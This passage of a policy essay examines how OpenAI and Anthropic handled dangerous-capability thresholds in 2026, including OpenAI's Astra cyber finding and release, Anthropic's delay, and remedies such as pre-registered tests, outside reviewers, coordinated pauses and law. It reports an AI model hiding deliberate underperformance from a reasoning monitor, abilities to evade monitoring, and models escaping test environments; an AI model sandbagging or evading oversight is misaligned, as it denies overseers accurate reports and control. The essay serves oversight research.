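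In August, OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work with software tools, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

Whether this complied with the framework depends on the burden of proof. The framework requires a halt if a model has reached the Critical level. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach it, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, which OpenAI supplied. But in February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Applying the same test to Astra would have required OpenAI to stop all development on 7 August, unless it had already specified the missing standards.

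OpenAI still acted quickly, and on uncertain evidence. Constantin wrote in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That is some evidence that the government didn't order the slowdown, though it doesn't rule out informal pressure.

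### Two pauses with different causes

On 18 August, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra's other workloads also remained paused, but some of its training and testing already met the new requirements and continued.

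The threshold was not the only cause of these actions. On 1 September, OpenAI explained that the two-week pause, the clearest stop, had followed the Hugging Face incident. That was an actual break-in, and the company might have paused that training because of it even without a written framework. The threshold probably had more to do with the extra controls on Astra. OpenAI had two reasons for keeping the largest run on hold, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

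OpenAI reported that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

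In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite prompted by models that were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. OpenAI was therefore late by its own schedule and was rewriting a rule while a model was close to triggering it.

OpenAI may also have changed who does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

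### A finding that OpenAI could have avoided

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, although it could easily have concluded from the evidence that Astra had not.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. Rather than dismiss the perfect score as memorisation, OpenAI built a new test from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

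OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without any hints. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They told Astra to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

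That is two targets, and the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular, an outside testing company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In its tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. OpenAI could have made a respectable argument for rating Astra just below Critical by quoting Irregular's result and pointing to the word "many", but it didn't.

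OpenAI was also strict about Astra's biology tests, where a refusal to answer can make a model look less capable than it is. Astra scored 63% on one multiple-choice test, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning. OpenAI then counted the refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. This put Astra above the warning threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI rated it High for biology even though it suspected that two of the tests were saturated. The rating added little burden because OpenAI already had safeguards for models at that level.

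OpenAI had other reasons to accept the cybersecurity finding. It had already publicly admitted that it could not rule out the Critical level, and people would not have believed a reassuring verdict after the breach. A high rating may also help sales, since customers may want the model that is best at finding flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream.

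The finding also didn't block the release. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough and that the model would be available soon. A developer can more easily admit that a model has crossed a threshold after deciding to release it anyway.

### Astra's release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some legitimate security work.

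The framework requires a Critical model's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised that Astra's safeguards met this standard for release, and the company's leadership agreed. OpenAI followed the framework's procedure, but the framework doesn't say how much risk may remain.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusals alone are not enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI relies on further filters, monitoring and account bans to catch requests the model doesn't refuse, so the real risk should be lower.

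OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to underperform. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor had caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether the model could actually do so.

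OpenAI responded that Astra was less inclined to misbehave. In a test that gave models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But OpenAI later added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The framework suggests that the case for a High or Critical model's safeguards should hold even if the model is found to be able to undermine them. The case for Astra's safeguards depended heavily on the model's good behaviour. The same weakness also makes low scores on future threshold tests less trustworthy.

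OpenAI partly honoured this threshold. It accepted the finding, slowed its work and added expensive safeguards before the release, but it did not stop all development of Astra. It could argue that its new security requirements were the missing Critical standards and that it was free to continue once it had specified them. The framework's wording allows this, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the standards, and OpenAI doesn't have to publish them or get outside approval. But OpenAI's posts on 7 August and 1 September described its duty as strengthening safeguards and didn't mention the halt. They described many individual controls but no general standard that a later Critical model could pass or fail.

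### The framework that has not appeared

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell what it changes. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to turn its practices into rules. On 18 November, it published another account of its practices. It now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

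OpenAI therefore now monitors more strictly than its written rules require, but its practice on halting is still looser than the most natural reading of its rule. It could settle the halting question in the new framework by finally defining the Critical standards or by removing the requirement to halt.

The choice affects more than cybersecurity, because the instruction to halt also applies to Critical models in biology and AI research. In AI research, OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can fully automate the work. Halting at that point would set OpenAI back far more than Astra's pauses did, because it would interrupt work that could put the company ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI removes the instruction because it proved awkward for Astra, it will also remove it for AI research, where keeping it would be hardest.

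### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company postponed the public release of its newest model and limited staff use of it. Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also held back full internal use of a model while it did more testing and improved its monitoring and controls.

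The six weeks end on about 11 January 2027. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic has not published a target for either the delay or the possible extension, such as a share of attacks that the filters must block. It can release the model when it decides that it is satisfied, and outsiders have no target to check that decision against.

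Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and as a demonstration of principles that Amodei wants Congress to turn into law. Amodei does not present the delay as the result of a crossed threshold. The essay calls for developers to slow down enough to build AI safely but describes stopping altogether as neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes that developers can make it safe. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief, but the essay's opening argument gives no observable sign that would change the company's mind.

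A threshold may still have caused the delay. Anthropic's policy requires filters for models past its lower weapons threshold, so the company had to wait if its existing filters fell short of that requirement. Earlier that month, Anthropic had also determined that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. But it hasn't publicly connected the delay to either threshold, so there is no good basis for saying that it honoured one.

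In one respect the delay is stronger evidence of caution than a kept promise would be, because nine months earlier Anthropic had removed its general commitment to pause. It then held back a model on its own, hoping to persuade others to do the same. This suggests that a developer can act on a warning without a binding rule, but also that the action depends on what its leaders think at the time.

Staff may have influenced them. On 24 November, six days before the announcement, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to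 stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The Axios report doesn't show that employees caused the delay. "Many" could mean a few dozen people at companies with thousands of staff. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused" the releases, so the decision may have come before the article. Still, the report suggests that some of the pressure inside these companies is against release. Some of the people who know the test results best consider them more alarming than the official ratings indicate.

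### What the cases have in common

| Case | Threshold | What prompted the action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Honoured, with one security requirement relaxed beforehand | Test results | Added safeguards |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer 2026 | None involved | An incident | Temporary stop to some training |
| Astra, August to September 2026 | Partly honoured | Test results, soon after an incident | Some work paused, added safeguards, limited access |
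| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | None named | Inadequate filters, perhaps also staff or outside pressure | Delay and limited staff use |

No developer in these cases announced that it was giving up a model. Opus 4 and Astra reached the public, and Anthropic expects to release its next model once the safeguards improve. The cases show that developers will pay for filters and monitoring and accept some weeks of delay. They are little evidence of what a developer would do if no available safeguard were good enough and honouring the threshold meant stopping for a year.

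The table also doesn't give a reliable success rate. Only two cases, Opus 4 and Astra, clearly involve a threshold, and one of those is a partial success. Even three complete successes in a random sample of three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with developers honouring only 37% of their thresholds. The cases in the table are not a random sample either. OpenAI's response to Astra drew on what it had learned from the breach a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic was writing after a summer in which models from several companies had escaped from their test environments.

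The bigger problem is that developers usually announce it when they restrict a model, but may leave no public record when they explain a result away. Suppose that models cross 20 thresholds and developers honour half of them. If the public hears about all ten that they honoured but only one of the ten that they explained away, developers will appear to have honoured ten out of eleven, or 91%, when the true rate is 50%.

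Some of the bias also runs in the opposite direction, making honoured thresholds look rarer than they are. Developers get little attention for honouring a threshold, as OpenAI did when it kept its High safeguards for biology on Astra, while a watchdog that finds a possible breach has good reason to publicise it. Nobody can tell which bias is larger without a list of every result that came near a threshold. The cases do show that developers won't always make excuses, since OpenAI had several good ones for Astra and didn't use them.

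## Making thresholds harder to explain away

OpenAI had good excuses available for Astra but chose not to use them. A better framework would depend less on developers making that choice. Each remedy below counters particular kinds of excuse.

| Remedy | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Triggers and analysis fixed in advance | Reading a result as harmless, disputing the threshold |
| A rule-out standard by default | Treating an unclear result as a pass |
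| A small automatic response at an earlier threshold | Doing nothing while the argument continues |
| Outside judges | Reading a result as harmless, disputing the threshold |
| A waiting period for loosened rules | Revising the framework just before a release |
| Protected dissent | Any excuse that staff can recognise as new |
| Agreements to pause together | Citing competitors as a reason to carry on |
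| Legal duties | Breaking or changing the framework quietly |

Medical researchers have used several of these together for decades.

### How drug trials decide when to stop

A company testing its own drug has spent years on it, wants a good result and can usually find a reason to discount a bad one. Looking at the data repeatedly gives the company more chances to see what it wants. If researchers check the results five times during a trial, using the usual 5% standard of statistical significance each time, they have about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at least once, even if the drug does nothing.

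Statisticians therefore set stopping boundaries before the trial begins. These are the boundaries for five equally spaced checks in a common design, the O'Brien-Fleming design. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug has no effect.

| Check | Stop if the p-value is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.023 |
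| 5 | 0.041 |

These boundaries keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. To protect patients, many trials set a boundary for harm that takes less evidence to cross than the one for benefit.

An independent monitoring board applies the boundaries. Its members have no stake in the drug, and they see each group's results while the company and the treating doctors do not. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors were already prescribing to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats linked to sudden death. In 1989, the board recommended stopping two of the drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. Doctors who trusted the drugs might well have put the early deaths down to bad luck, but they did not review the figures.

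The board only advises, and the sponsor can overrule it, but can't easily do so in private. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that sponsors tell it about every board recommendation that concerns safety, and it can halt a trial itself. Ethics committees can withdraw their approval, and board members can resign. Sponsors are also sometimes more cautious than their boards advise. In 2004, the US National Institutes of Health stopped a large trial of oestrogen because of strokes, although its board was divided and the results had not crossed a boundary.

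A board can also object to how a company describes its results. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring board had seen newer data suggesting an efficacy between 69% and 74%, and it complained to the company and to government health officials. The officials made the complaint public within a day, and later that week AstraZeneca published a figure of 76%. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, but readers did not learn about the doubts in the private version until November.

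The comparison with drug trials is limited because a developer keeps changing its model, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial. AI testers also have to measure substitutes for the harm they fear, rather than counting deaths or strokes as drug trials do. The hardest feature to copy is keeping the sponsor unaware of the results, since a developer uses its own models every day. The developer could still let an outside group write the decisive tasks, keep them secret and score the model before telling the company how it did. Keeping the tasks secret would also prevent the model from memorising the answers.

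### Fixing the analysis before the test

Before each round of testing, a developer could write a plan like a clinical trial protocol and file it with an outside body. The plan would list the tasks, the scaffolding, the number of attempts, the grading method, the baseline and the score that counts as crossing the threshold. It would also list the faults that would invalidate a test, and require the developer to apply the safeguards until it had run a replacement test.

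Suppose there are five defensible ways to analyse a set of results, and each has an 80% chance of flagging a model that has crossed the threshold. A developer that picks one in advance will catch the model 80% of the time. If it picks the most reassuring one afterwards, it will catch the model only when all five flag it, which happens 33% of the time if they are independent. Analyses of the same data are usually correlated, so the actual drop in detection would be smaller.

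The plan has to specify both the threshold score and what the developer will do if a model reaches it. Anthropic had set a threshold of 0.6 on one of its research tests before Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, but it had not committed to a particular response, and its argument ended up relying mainly on a staff survey.

Existing frameworks are a long way from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

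Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could close much of the gap by making promises that other companies have already made.

Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50% for saying how they decide whether to go ahead, but all twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they will accept in terms an outsider could check. Most developers have written down how they decide without specifying how much danger would stop them from going ahead.

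The study has clear limits. The researchers scored what companies promised rather than what they did, so a careful company with a short document scores badly. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

The main objection to precise triggers is that they can lead developers to put effort into the wrong things. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements seemed to be "distorting our safety efforts". Williams and Freund also think it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Both points count much more against fixing a test years ahead, when nobody knows what future models will be like, than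 against fixing the analysis a week ahead. A developer could write a new plan for each model, just as researchers write a protocol for each trial.

### A number that is hard to dispute

In late 2026, the leading developers discussed a trigger far simpler than any of these tests. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

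To measure it, testers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

If the model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

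One advantage of using a model's ability to predict text as a trigger is that nobody has to grade an essay, recruit volunteers or decide what "significantly" means. Two laboratories testing the same model on the same text should get the same result. Better prediction has also accompanied greater general ability through much of the history of language models.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could make things worse, because it can make a model much better at hacking or long projects without making it better at predicting text. A developer near its limit could keep its perplexity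 score unchanged and put all its effort into reinforcement learning.

This test is also easier to game than most ability tests, because the developer wants the model to look *less* capable. It could submit a version tuned in a way that happens to make it worse at predicting ordinary prose. To guard against this, outside testers would need access to the model at an agreed stage of training and a text the developer had not seen.

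The two positions are easier to reconcile if a developer has to make its case for safety when a score passes the limit, but still has to test for dangerous abilities when the score falls short. The WHO has a similar rule for smallpox. Countries must report even a single case to it, and they must still report other dangerous outbreaks when they have no smallpox. Developers would still have some reason to favour reinforcement learning, but they would gain less from it.

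### When the result is unclear

Some results will remain ambiguous however carefully a developer plans. For these, a framework can make the rule-out standard the default, so that the developer applies safeguards when in doubt. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI used the standard to rate models as High, but not to decide whether Astra had triggered the company's instruction to halt.

The objection is that a developer with saturated tests may never be able to show that a model is below the threshold. Every new model would then count as past it, and the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. That may be acceptable when the response is filters and extra security, but few companies would agree to stop all training because their tests couldn't rule out danger.

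It helps to start with a smaller response, because a developer can set the threshold for it lower. In the earlier example, full safeguards were worthwhile above a 10% chance of a crossing. A measure that costs a twentieth as much and prevents half of the loss is worthwhile above about 1%. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards, but has not yet done so.

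A developer could build a ladder of responses on that basis. The figures here are only an illustration:

| Chance that the model has crossed | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Above 1% | Log all use, inform an outside evaluator, schedule a harder test |
| Above 10% | Apply the required safeguards |
| Above 40% | Stop further training until outsiders accept the safety case |

A ladder of thresholds also gives developers less to gain from excuses. With a single threshold at a doubling of progress, estimates of 1.97 and 2 can have very different consequences, so a developer has reason to argue over the 1.5% difference. On a ladder, a small change in the estimate usually doesn't change what the developer must do, and most of the protections are already in place before the expensive decision arrives.

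Someone still has to estimate the probability, and the company's own staff will tend to choose a number just below the next rung. Small responses can also become routine. NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle was meant to stop flights, but a manager waived it six times in a row. To prevent that, the framework could apply the next rung automatically if the developer has not settled the question within, say, 60 days.

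### Letting outsiders judge

Several of these remedies work better if someone other than the developer decides whether a trigger has gone off. At present, outsiders mostly comment after the developer has decided.

Anthropic's policy goes further than most by guaranteeing full outside review of some heavily redacted reports. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a report is redacted enough to qualify, even if the other three disagree. But the guarantee also applies only if the company has concluded that a model is past the policy's AI-research threshold.

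In a full review, at least one reviewer must see each section with nothing removed except what the law requires. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, and comment on whether the redactions are justified and whether any matter to a point where they disagree with Anthropic. Reviewers must not have relatives, partners or housemates at Anthropic. They can't publish confidential details, but they can criticise how Anthropic behaved during the review.

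The company has also begun to offer more access than the policy requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun receiving access like an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

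Outside review has already caught errors. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found the miscounted survey answer and judged the evidence inadequate, though it accepted the conclusion. But METR published its review in May, months after the model's release. In November, it judged that Anthropic's July models, by then nearly four months old, might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board's own review, and may require this later. Until reviews are finished that early, reviewers can embarrass the company over a decision but can rarely change it. A clinical trial's monitoring board, by contrast, gives its advice while there is still time to protect the patients.

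Redactions make an outside review less useful to other readers, who can't fully check the reasoning without all the evidence. Readers who see only the verdict have to trust the reviewer, which is still better than having to trust the developer. In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove. A second reviewer with the same access could at least show whether METR's judgement was unusual.

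An earlier pilot went more smoothly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the cases noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Answering whether agents might escape control probably reveals less to rivals than answering how fast a company's research is moving.

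Stelling and colleagues studied twelve developers' frameworks. None promised to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and publish them without suppression, so all twelve scored 0% on that criterion. Developers could easily add this promise, with an exception for secrets that would help attackers or competitors. They could also agree to release the redacted evidence after a year or two, when most of its commercial value would be gone.

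The larger objection to outside judges is that there are few of them. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. If METR has to judge every leading developer, it could lose the access it needs for its work after a dispute with one of them. An evaluator that a company can drop after an unwelcome verdict is less independent than a trial board whose members the sponsor can't quietly replace midway.

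### Making loosened rules wait

A waiting period would make it harder for a developer to avoid a rule by loosening it. The developer could tighten a rule immediately, but a looser rule would take effect only after, say, 90 days. Any model the developer tested in the meantime would have to meet the old rule.

Anthropic's policy only requires it to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. If changes had to wait 90 days after publication, the exclusion for insiders that Anthropic made on 14 May 2025 would have started on 12 August, long after the release of Claude Opus 4. The narrower research threshold of 8 July 2026 would have started on 6 October, so Anthropic would have judged its July models under the April wording. It might have reached the same conclusions, but without raising the question of whether the revision had helped.

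Stelling and colleagues describe a related case at xAI, which published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework that no longer contained them. The draft was not binding, and xAI may have had other reasons for removing the thresholds. A waiting period would not have applied, because the thresholds had never formally been in force. A developer could exploit this gap by calling every framework a draft.

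A mistaken rule would also stay in force for three months. That may cause problems, and Mowshowitz accepts some of them in arguing for honouring thresholds. For a rule that would stop all training, the framework could let an outside panel approve an earlier change and publish its reasons.

Deciding which changes count as loosening is harder. Anthropic called its April 2026 rewording of the research threshold minor, and its May rewording of the weapons threshold was stricter in one respect and looser in another. The simplest rule is to delay any change that could let a model pass a threshold it would have failed under the old wording. A developer could still publish looser rules long before it needed them, but it would then know less about which ones would be convenient.

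### Staff who disagree

Employees often know when an argument is new, because they remember what their colleagues expected before the results came in. Anthropic shares the full risk report with at least 200 employees. If each had an independent 1% chance of speaking up about a misleading passage in the public version, the chance that at least one would do so is 87%. But people don't act independently. As in the smoke experiment, each reader may see that nobody else looks worried and assume the passage is fine.

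Anthropic's policy gives some protection to staff who report suspected breaches. They can do so anonymously and choose who receives the report. One option is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about that officer can go to a board member. The board receives a summary of the reports every quarter. Anthropic promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026, Anthropic also published an informal way for employees to ask whether something might be a violation.

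These channels are for reporting breaches of the policy, and explaining a result away may not be a breach. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so an employee who thinks the officer has read a threshold too generously may have only a disagreement to report. Before each round of tests, the company could ask staff which results would worry them, then publish their anonymous answers next to the results. It could also attach dissenting opinions to the risk report, as courts do with their judgments.

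Companies will worry about leaks and staff who use a safety channel to pursue other grievances. Dissent also can't stop a decision by itself. Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger and their managers heard them, but the launch went ahead. A record of the objection would have helped most if someone outside the chain of command had received it before the launch.

### Pausing together

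A developer that fears losing ground to its rivals has a strong reason to find that its model is safe. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed removing that reason with an agreement among developers. If a model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop training and deploying it, along with similar models. It would also notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models too. All of them would restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. They would resume only after investigating the ability and adding adequate protections.

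The agreement could take four forms. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, all hire the same auditor and agree to pause when it found a failure, or follow a law that required them to pause. The biggest legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. Using a shared auditor would ease this obstacle because competitors wouldn't negotiate directly with each other.

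Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how dangerous an ability must be, which developers now argue about.

A shared pause also makes false alarms more disruptive. If four developers each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there is a 19% chance that at least one false alarm will stop all four. Developers would want a very high trigger. Alaga and Schuett agree that it should be high because pausing is intrusive, but they also want it to catch every truly dangerous model. A developer about to fail a test would face pressure from its rivals as well as its own investors. Companies outside the agreement would gain the most from a pause.

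Amodei's November essay opposes a pause but supports slowing down together. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits has a similar aim. Both would still require the companies to agree on how to tell when one of them has reached a limit.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers choose the standards and methods in their frameworks but requires them to follow what they publish, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. A developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*.

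A large developer that departs from its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably qualify for that exception, because it matched the company's central estimate.

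The law is much better at preventing open breaches than at preventing excuses. A company that ignores its threshold breaks the law, but one that concludes in good faith that its model has not crossed the threshold may comply. A company can also loosen the threshold if it publishes a reason. It has a grace period to do so, so the public may learn of the new threshold after the release it affected.

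Opinions differ on how well the state can check any of this. In its legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

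Singer and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law. They describe a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. They see the law's main purpose for now as producing evidence for later rules. But they also write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Developers are therefore already using the discretion the bargain gives them, while the state still has to build its means of verifying what they claim. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's.

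Developers of general-purpose AI can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. When they change a framework, they must record how and why, and send the office an unredacted copy within five business days. They must also review the framework regularly and list any departures from it, with reasons. If a model's risks are unacceptable by the signatory's own criteria, the signatory must act, for example by restricting the model or not releasing it.

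The EU approach gives a regulator the full text and an account of the lapses, while California relies more on what companies publish. A regulator can notice if a company has loosened three thresholds in a year, each time shortly before a release. But in both places the developer still chooses its thresholds, designs most of the tests and is the first to judge what the results mean.

Laws also contain triggers for reporting incidents, and these have gaps too. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed an eight-step procedure for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, ran ten incidents through it, and then varied the details to see when the result changed. The procedure escalated five incidents, including a state-sponsored cyberattack, issued a lower-level alert for two, and discarded three. The discarded incidents included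 an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case in which people had failed to pass on a credible warning.

The exercise worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear link to AI. It worked less well for harms that build up from many small events, such as the roughly 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour that xAI's Grok produced at its peak. The procedure caught that case only because one of its steps is to group incidents with the same root cause and judge them together.

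Gomez and colleagues find that neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules include a comparable step, and that both usually require developers to report only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can detect the theft but may never learn what the thief did with the weights. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can be reportable before any such harm.

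The study is more a design exercise than a measurement. The same people designed the procedure, chose the incidents and ran the test, and there is no agreed list of which incidents deserved escalation. The study's point about grouping still applies directly to capability thresholds, because a developer that has to assess all its worrying results together can't dismiss them one at a time.

Amodei has proposed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced models. Auditors and embedded evaluators would make it harder for developers to excuse themselves in private, but a speed limit would raise the same disputes over baselines that Anthropic's threshold did. A more modest law could let developers keep choosing their own thresholds but stop them from deciding alone what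 those thresholds mean. A developer that wanted to rely on an unwritten condition, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, would have to ask a regulator first. The regulator would need staff who understand the models about as well as the company does, and most people with that knowledge currently work for the companies.
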